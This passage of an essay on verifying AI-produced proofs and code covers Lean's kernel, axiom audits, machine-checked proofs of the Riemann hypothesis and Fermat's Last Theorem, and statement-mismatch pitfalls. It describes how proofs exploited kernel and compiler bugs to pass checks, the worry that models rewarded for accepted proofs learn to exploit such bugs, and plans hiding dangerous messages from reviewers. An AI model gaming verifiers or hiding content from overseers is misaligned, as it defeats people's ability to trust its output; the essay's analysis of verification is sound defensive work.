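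If a security review lists a vulnerability with a reproducer, the requester can run the reproducer to check it. An empty list is harder to check because it claims that no vulnerability exists. Several of Aaronson's questions have the same asymmetry because they ask where, "if anywhere", something can be found. If the genie named a place to look for intact dinosaur DNA, palaeontologists could dig there, but they would have no quick way to confirm an answer that there was none anywhere.

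The molecule is a prediction about the physical world, like Wei's diet, and its notation does not show whether it works. Wentworth makes a similar point about a paper claiming that a certain protein controls inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to show whether the result is right. The molecule must also do no serious harm, so the prediction includes a claim that something is absent.

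Strictly speaking, NP does not apply to such predictions. Wentworth argued that most real-world problems lie outside NP, and gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term values. A commenter replied that this is not a mathematical problem, so it does not belong to any complexity class. Counting all the solutions to a logical formula, by contrast, is a well-defined problem that researchers believe is outside NP. A computer could count them by brute force, given enough time, but nobody can write down a calculation that would choose the refrigerator. More computing power may eventually settle a hard mathematical question, but it cannot settle a question that nobody has defined or replace a measurement that nobody has made.

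### Claims that nothing exists

Claims of absence belong to the complexity class coNP, the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. One such problem is to decide whether it is true that no selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. One selection that does add up to the target proves the answer is no, but no single selection can prove it is yes. A list of 100 numbers has 2^100 selections, or about 10^30, so a record of a billion that failed would leave almost all of them unchecked.

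Some methods avoid trying every selection, but nobody knows one that is fast for all lists. If every true claim of this kind had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class, because every problem in coNP can be translated into this one. Most researchers think the two classes are different, though nobody has proved it. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post applied the idea to plans written by an AI, calling the question of whether a plan is free of hidden dangerous messages "more co-NPish than NP-ish". Even if a plan has no hidden message, reading it does not make that easy to confirm.

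The same difficulty limits Christiano's suggestion of using AI to point out flaws. Another commenter described a loop in which the AI names a problem, people fix it, and the AI looks for the next one. Each round may improve the code, but people also want to know when it does exactly what they intended. The loop stops when the AI reports no further problems, and people cannot confirm that report the way they can confirm a problem the AI has named.

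Sometimes a proof supplies the missing certificate. The divisors of 70 below 70 are 1, 2, 5, 7, 10, 14 and 35, which add up to 74. One could confirm that no selection of them adds up to 70 by trying all 128, but a proof is shorter. A selection that adds up to 70 would have to leave out numbers that add up to 4. Only 1 and 2 are small enough to leave out, and together they make 3, so no such selection exists. The proof is short because it uses the sum of the whole list. Similarly, the two 135-digit factors of RSA-896 prove that it has no smaller factor apart from 1. Both are prime, which a computer can confirm quickly, and a number has only one factorisation into primes.

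Claims about software are harder to check. A claim that no input makes a program misbehave can cover unlimited inputs, and no general procedure can decide all such claims, but particular programs may still have proofs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that nobody will have a method that predicts the consequences of every piece of code, but that programmers routinely predict some consequences of specific pieces and can write code that is easier to verify.

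A requester can sometimes get the same benefit by asking for something simpler. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that most websites do not let visitors submit raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. These sites instead accept a more restricted format, such as Markdown, which gives visitors less control over how their comments look but leaves the site with far fewer possibilities to rule out.

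## Proofs checked by machine

A requester who receives a formal proof can use a program to check it, without following the argument or trusting its author. In November 2026, such a program confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, before anyone had written a human-readable version. Four months earlier, the same program had accepted an invalid disproof of another well-known conjecture.

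### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. Anyone who needs one of these results can cite it instead of proving it again.

A theorem in Lean is written as a name, then a statement, then a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses the example of a theorem named two_eq_two, whose statement is 2 = 2. Lean's notation can express false statements as well as true ones, so a well-formed statement is no evidence that the theorem holds.

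Lean treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. A proof of "A and B" is a pair made up of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair and swaps its halves. People and AI systems usually write shorter commands, called tactics, from which Lean builds the proof term.

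The kernel then works out the term's type. In the example, the function takes a pair whose first half proves A and whose second half proves B, and returns the swapped pair, which proves "B and A". Its type is therefore "if A and B, then B and A", which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the function had returned the pair unswapped, its type would have been "if A and B, then A and B", and the kernel would have rejected it. Mistakes in the software that builds terms from tactics don't let a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the resulting term.

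An accepted proof may still depend on something that nobody has proved. Someone with an unfinished proof can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean treats that step as done. This is convenient during the work, but "sorry" can fill any gap, even in the proof of a false statement. Lean shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, but the Lean reference manual warns that the marks appear even when the proof uses an earlier result that contains a "sorry".

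To find such gaps, a checker asks Lean to list the theorem's axioms, the assumptions that it takes without proof. Any "sorry", however deeply buried, appears in the list as an axiom called sorryAx. A finished proof should use at most Lean's three standard axioms:

- *propext*: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- *Classical.choice*: if a type has at least one member, a proof can pick one.
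- *Quot.sound*: when a proof groups related objects together, they become equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 do when both count as the same fraction.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list of axioms matters. Lean can prove some facts by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. For one text-handling function, the two methods disagreed. When asked for a tiny slice of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's definition returned nothing, while the compiled code returned the entire text. Together these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the proof still received check marks. But its list of axioms had a fourth entry, which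 showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

The manual recommends stricter checks for proofs that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs nobody has reviewed. A tool called comparator starts from a trusted file containing only the statement. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where the code cannot damage the computer, and exports the result as plain data. It then confirms that the proof's statement matches the trusted one and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It can also check the data with several separately written kernels.

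### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's 199-page paper in October had shown only that none has a real part above 7/8.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that the release consisted of 175,187 files, with 17,374,215 lines of Lean, and a four-page note that did not contain the proof. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and that it would be inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document.

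He also wrote that a paper would have run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the Lean version long on purpose because he could not produce anything readable anyway. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the true figure at about 60,000 pages.

Other people began checking the files at once. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who had earlier described the prompt for the cycle double cover proof, kept a public record. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these results from the day of the release:

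| Check | What it could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Errors or missing parts | No errors |
| List the axioms of the five main theorems | A hidden "sorry" or an extra assumption | Only the three standard axioms |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | Theorems added without a kernel check | All 175,187 accepted |
| Run nanoda, a separately written kernel | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes |
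| Run con-leche, a kernel with its own correctness proof | A kernel bug or a flaw in Lean's logic | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Run lean4lean, another checker | A bug in the other checkers | All files accepted, five of them after Sutherland raised a time limit |
| Compare the theorems with a separate file of statements | A proof of some other theorem | All five matched |

Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which mattered because a doctored library could have changed the meaning of the statement. The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not process one of the definitions and returned no result, so he used a newer one. Sutherland edits a number theory journal, as Fukui points out, but he ran programs here rather than refereeing a paper.

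Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the compilation, the axiom list, the replay and the nanoda check. All four had finished without errors by 21 November, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could run them.

That day the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

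Volunteers also tried to shorten the proof. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only 6.6 per cent of it belonged to the final argument. The rest consisted of tools the argument needed, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting unused code could remove only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

Rewriting the proof worked much better. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a compact edition with about 76,000 lines of code and a more readable one with about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems. By the next day, all six kernels that Rubinstein's team ran on the compact edition had accepted it. Jay estimated that this edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the estimate took its conversion rate from Alpöge's joke. The same calculation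 with 60,000 pages instead gives about 310.

### What checking costs

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic had Claude write a formal version. According to the company's technical note, agents worked largely autonomously for eleven days, and people "wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement" of the goal. The resulting proof had more than 13.4 million lines.

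Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who was leading a five-year project to formalise the theorem, to look at the proof. Buzzard writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, that he put the files in a sandbox because unknown code might delete everything on his computer. He tried to compile them, but his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He wrote in an earlier Xena post, *FLT* (2026), that even on that machine the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. The proof compiled and passed comparator.

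A requester with an ordinary laptop could not have repeated this. Requesters don't need mathematical expertise to check a formal proof, but for a very long one they need a large computer or must trust someone who has one.

Most of the computing time can come before the kernel check. Jay reports that the original Riemann proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, whereas con-leche checked the exported data in minutes. But that data filled about 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland estimated that con-leche needed around 50 gigabytes of memory to check it. The compact edition compiles in one or two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. The producer's extra work made it possible for many more people to run the check.

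Machine-checked proofs will get longer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. De Moura wrote that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to this size, and that the kernels will need to check changes without starting from scratch each time.

### A false proof that passed

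The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a certain procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The procedure is to halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs.

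The kernel bug involved types defined partly in terms of themselves, such as a tree defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel first rewrites such a definition in a simpler form. If the definition included an extra argument that played no part in building the object, the rewriting dropped that argument before the kernel had checked it. An invalid expression in that argument could make the kernel accept a proof of False, the statement that is never true. Any statement follows from False, including the claim that the Collatz conjecture is wrong.

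Nanoda did check the hidden argument, but the older version failed to verify one detail of expressions that extract a part from a larger object, and the invalid expression relied on this gap. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and alerted Lean's developers, who produced a fix within an hour.

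Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thought the episode cast doubt on the whole idea of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared such checkers to a spare car that someone tows everywhere and that breaks down when the first car does. He also argued that Lean's kernel does too much. Systems with simpler logics can derive complicated kinds of definition from a few basic rules, which leaves less code to trust.

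His point about simplicity is good, but newer evidence favours independent checkers. After the Collatz case, an OpenAI cybersecurity system helped find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and according to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) blame the Collatz failure on blind spots that the checkers shared, which does not fit de Moura's account of two separate bugs. Their explanation is closer to what happened with lean4lean. A second checker adds much less protection when it copies code from the first, and lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had adapted that part of the code from the kernel.

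It is unclear how the AI came to use both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Such bugs could matter more in training, though, because a model rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts may learn to exploit them.

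### Kernels with their own proofs

Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, thought the real solution was a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. He began on 30 July with a program that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He then turned to proving a checker correct once and for all. Claude wrote the new checker, con-leche, and its proof under his close supervision.

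The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type a member of the set. False becomes the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would have to be a member of a set with no members, which is impossible. This covers every proof that anyone could submit, not just the ones people have tried in testing. It also addresses the concern that Lean's logic might be inconsistent even if implemented perfectly.

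Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But its guarantee has limits. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, as does most of mathematics. Finally, the proof covers con-leche's source code, and the compiler could introduce an error into the version that runs.

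To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language. He then used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A compiler bug could now make both programs accept the same false proof only if it affected both languages in compatible ways, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

DeMillo and Lipton object that such measures only move the trust elsewhere. Kernels depend on compilers, which depend on operating systems, and so on. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that reading a program's code cannot show it is safe, because the tools that turn the code into a running program could be compromised. They also worry that a single false theorem in a shared library could let people prove anything that builds on it.

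The chain of trust gives little reason to doubt the Riemann proof. Several kernels, written in different programming languages and run on different people's computers, accepted it. The nanoda check also covered every earlier result the main theorems depend on, including those from Mathlib, so a false theorem among them would have had to pass that check too. Software cannot remove the remaining risk that the formal statement does not mean what people intended.

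### Correct but not understood

DeMillo and Lipton have a second objection, which would hold even if the checkers were perfect. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticise it, teach it and use it. Their new paper, a response to OpenAI's October manuscripts, applies this argument to AI. A kernel only accepts or rejects a proof. A proof is valuable largely for the ideas that readers can take from it and use on other problems, so a proof that nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all". They challenge AI developers to pick one important theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can answer questions from the audience.

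De Toffoli and Duede make a related argument about Alpöge's release in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, partly so that readers can check it themselves instead of relying on others' word. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would not claim to know such a result is true until he had studied the proof and convinced himself.

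Checking the Riemann proof has taught mathematicians little about why the hypothesis is true, as these critics say. But mathematicians also relied on authority before Lean. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. It combined some 250 pages of argument with three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the journal's referees were reportedly only "99% certain" and could not check all the computations. Hales and others then spent about 20 person-years on a formal proof, which confirmed the conjecture.

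Fukui's reply to the critics is that checking correctness and understanding a proof are separate jobs, which referees happened to do together. A kernel can check correctness but cannot provide understanding. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who tried to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer, without looking for an error, thought the paper very unlikely to be right and advised formalising it in Lean. Fukui had never written any Lean, but spent months doing so with AI coding agents. One step would not go through because the manuscript had assumed that a formula that is not itself a square can never have a square value. But t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, and it still equals 1, a square, when t = 0. Formalising the step forced Fukui to write down the missing claim, and it was then obvious that the sixty-page paper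 had no proof of it, though Lean had not pointed to the mistake.

Someone who asks an AI for a proof and cannot judge it is in a similar position. A readable argument might not help them much, because it could look just as convincing with a gap. A machine-checked formal proof at least shows them that the formal statement follows from the axioms. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) suggests that the 1979 argument survives only as a narrower claim, that no formal check can establish that the statement captures the question people had in mind.

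How much a formal check adds also depends on what people knew before. Experts had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades. Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure that it was sound, and wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" new about the mathematics from Anthropic's version. With the Riemann hypothesis, the check settled whether the theorem was true before the proof had been fully explained, and the explanation is still incomplete.

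Fukui calls the missing understanding an "understanding debt". Mathematicians need that understanding if they want to use a proof's methods elsewhere, and they can gain it for at least some AI proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts worked out how the proof of October's result on the zeta function works.

Work on the full proof has started. By 22 November Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims, whose proofs remain to be written out. AI agents have also written a unit-by-unit explanation of the compact edition, which no human had refereed when Fukui's paper appeared. Three days after the Lean community certified the result,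 the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open collaboration whose goals include a proof that people can read.

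## Whether the checked statement is the one that was asked for

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement says what the requester meant. Comparator doesn't remove this problem, because somebody has to write the trusted file that it compares the proof with. In his November post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard makes this the first thing to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. His example is a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, preceded by a line that loads the library:

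| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `import Mathlib` | Load the standard library |
| `def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=` | Give this name to the following statement |
| `∀ a b c n : ℕ,` | For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, |
| `n ≥ 3 →` | if n is at least 3, then |
| `a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ |

The mistake is in the symbol ℕ, because Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers and Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though it still compiles. Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to notice the error. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes it.

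No proof of the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem can compile, so an AI asked to prove it would fail. But an AI asked to prove or disprove it could give a counterexample in which all three variables are zero. The kernel would correctly accept this as a disproof of the faulty version, though it doesn't disprove the actual theorem.

A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. Suppose the author requires positive numbers but accidentally adds the condition that c is smaller than a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so it can't equal aⁿ + bⁿ, and the theorem has a one-line proof. That proof would pass every check in the previous section.

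### Conventions and definitions

Even someone who can read every symbol may miss a convention. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example based on the equation x + y = n. Let m be the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so m is undefined in ordinary mathematics. But Lean's usual operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean treats m as 0 and accepts proofs about it.

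A statement also depends on the definitions of its terms, so someone has to check those too. The Hodge conjecture is an open problem in geometry. A Lean version proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture, because Mathlib does not yet define some of the concepts.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof covers tens of thousands of pages. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced a formal proof whose final statement takes only a few lines. But the file containing that statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, including the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that give the statement its meaning. Many of these definitions describe the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no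 general pattern. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's formalisations, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and a valid proof impossible. But this reasoning applies only to errors that make the statement false. A definition loose enough to include groups that should not be on the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

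Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis took far less reading, because it was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of Alpöge's release, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. October's result on the zeta function also uses Mathlib's definition of the function, and Leech and colleagues say this leaves little room for rigging.

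The generalised hypothesis required more care because Alpöge's release supplied its own statements for Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests these statements by removing one clause at a time and checking which extra cases they would then cover. One statement concerns zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make it false, and therefore unprovable, because some L-functions have many zeros with real part exactly 0. Covering too few zeros, such as only those with real parts between 1/4 and 3/4, would produce a weaker theorem that could still pass the check.

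A short request can therefore still require a lot of reading. "Prove the Hodge conjecture" is as short as "prove the Riemann hypothesis", but a reader of the first has 10,000 extra lines to check. When the terms are already in a vetted library, a specialist can read nine lines instead of a 199-page paper. A requester who doesn't know Lean still needs that specialist, but for much less time.

### The October release

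Many of the results OpenAI published in October have been read even less than this. According to Buzzard, about 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. Quanta Magazine puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third, and Leech and colleagues' figure for complete certificates was 42 per cent. These counts may differ because they measure different things, and because OpenAI said it would add formalisations as it obtained them.

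Buzzard writes on Xena that 290 of the theorems have Lean code, but that for around 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers this an impressive achievement. However, someone who wanted a proof of Lech's conjecture and knew only that the code compiled would be relying on a check of a different result.

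OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It said that it was sharing formalisations of many of the proofs, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some were incomplete. But summaries of the release can easily lose this distinction. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results in computer science and related fields, puts a "Lean" badge on each family of papers that has a formalisation, but the badge doesn't show which theorem the code proves.

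The catalogue also quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The three papers whose withdrawal Retraction Watch reported had no Lean code, and Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. This is weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, since more than half of the 722 had none and a single error seems to account for all three withdrawals. Still, Lean is good at catching a wrong sign in a proof, though it can't detect that a paper's main theorem is missing from the code.

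Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining statements would fail to match. In mid-November, five weeks after the release, people had not checked many of them.

### Translating a whole argument

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation, the automatic translation of mathematics into a formal language. In the easier task, someone has already translated the theorem's statement correctly, and the AI only has to find a proof that Lean accepts. The harder task is to translate a whole text while preserving the meaning of every definition and argument.

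A valid Lean proof of a theorem shows little about whether a written proof of it is correct. The researchers gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof, and asked for that proof in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean code as confirmation of the written proof would have been wrong.

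Bastounis and colleagues argue that no general algorithm can exist for the harder task. In the example of x + y = n, m clearly doesn't exist. But suppose a textbook defines m in the same way from a more complicated polynomial equation with many unknowns. A faithful translation is possible only if the equation has no solution for some n. To confirm that for one n, a translator must rule out infinitely many candidate solutions, which no general algorithm can do. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem, and so settle each n in turn, might search forever without finding an n that works. Bastounis and colleagues extend this reasoning to conclude that faithful translation in general is harder than any computational problem.

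Like the halting theorem, the result has limited practical importance, because a requester usually has only one statement, written in terms that mathematicians know to be well defined. Human translators face the same limit, but they can ask the author when a definition looks doubtful.

Actual mistranslations are better evidence. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another member, Brian Nugent, found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. The code compiled, and other AI systems had done most of the checking that it matched the textbooks.

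The technology has improved since then. Experts accepted Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Axiom has formalised a textbook of algebraic geometry. Readers need to check only one line for Fermat's theorem, but the textbook has thousands of statements, any of which could be wrong.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite, and released a written paper and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof does not match the written one, and give two examples.

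The first is a lemma about a function F and an operation N, which takes a derivative in one fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the result can be when one undoes N. Writing ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that do not depend on F. Both proofs break F into waves and add up their contributions. With four extra derivatives, the contributions shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative and makes its bound weaker. Since F is infinitely smooth, the extra derivative always exists, and the final theorem still follows.

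The other example comes from a step showing that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the local size of the difference between their velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The Lean proof also uses a simpler fact in place of a published theorem that the paper cites.

Both differences appear to be real. When the researchers asked about a particular passage, GPT-6 Astra described each difference in a little over three minutes, but confirming them by hand was delicate and time-consuming. Neither difference casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. They object that the code does not verify the written proof, which they think should go through ordinary peer review.

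One could reply that a valid proof of a correct formal statement still holds even if the paper explains it incorrectly. Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. By that definition, the Lean file is the proof, and the paper is an explanation that may contain mistakes. Nesterov adds that mathematicians have never really worked this way, and that to his knowledge none has ever submitted an article written strictly in Hilbert's system.

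The reply is right for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't help someone who uses the paper's four-derivative bound in another proof, because Lean has checked only the five-derivative version. That person has to compare both the lemma and the theorem in the paper with their Lean versions.

There was also a dispute about the theorem itself. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling the Navier–Stokes problem, and option C of its official statement from 2000 allows an outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's solution uses a very contrived force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no such force, and that within two weeks three mathematicians had shown that OpenAI's method could never work without one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago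 considered the Clay problem settled but said in September that "the most important problem is unsolved".

Howlett describes OpenAI's model as having exploited a loophole. That seems a little harsh, since option C was in the official statement, but the episode shows that a formal statement can match the written problem exactly and still miss what people wanted. Because the theorem's statement was short, mathematicians could see at once that it allowed a force, and could argue about whether that mattered, without first working through the proof.

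### Proving software against a contract

The same method can apply to software. As Leonardo de Moura explains in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean is also a programming language, so someone can write code in it, state properties the code should have and prove that it has them. These properties form a contract, and a requester who trusts the kernel could read the contract instead of the code.

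Suppose the request is for a program that sorts a list of numbers. A contract might require each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before it. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The contract must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Only the correctly sorted list meets both conditions. The conditions fit on a few lines and would stay the same even if the AI wrote thousands of lines of code to make the sorting faster.

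John Wentworth, who gave the halting example, doubts that this works for software in general. He imagines a contractor who delivers a large piece of code for an app. Stating formally what the app should do could take at least as much work as writing the code, and customers often don't understand what they want well enough to state it at all. AI systems can now draft the formal statement, but the customer still has to read it and decide whether it is right.

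Wentworth's objection is convincing for a whole app, but less so for a component with a simple purpose. Breitner's proof checker con-leche is a complicated program, but its main requirement, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, fits in one sentence. Some properties, such as "the program never reads memory outside its own data", also mean much the same for many programs, so people can work out the formal version once and reuse it.

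Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, argues that people will need contracts anyway, because AI agents will produce more changes than anyone can read. If agents make 200 changes a day and reviewers can read 20, the reviewers see a tenth of them. Even if they spot 80 per cent of the faults in what they read, they would catch only 8 per cent of all faults. Gholinejad expects that people could still judge the contracts and design decisions behind the changes, since these are "short, stable, human-approved and far fewer than the changes".

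Gholinejad labels this an opinion and reports no measured effect for OSTEON, a system built on the idea. An AI agent does OSTEON's review against the contracts, so the review is much weaker evidence than a proof that a kernel has accepted.

Unlike theorems, contracts can also go out of date as the software and its surroundings change. If a change relies on five recorded facts, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being out of date, the chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nearly half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the median file that named locations within the project, 9.5 to 22 per cent of those locations could not be found, depending on how one interprets the references. These files are looser than formal contracts, and a missing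 location does not prove that an instruction is wrong, but the missing locations suggest that people often fail to keep such descriptions current.

Security is especially hard to put into a contract. "No user can read another user's files" is a short sentence, but proving it requires a formal description of the operating system, the hardware and what an attacker can do. Wentworth expects that a good security specialist would be very suspicious of the assumptions in such a description. The proof would not cover an attack that used something the description left out, such as how long the computer takes to respond.

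## Why a security review that finds nothing is hard to check

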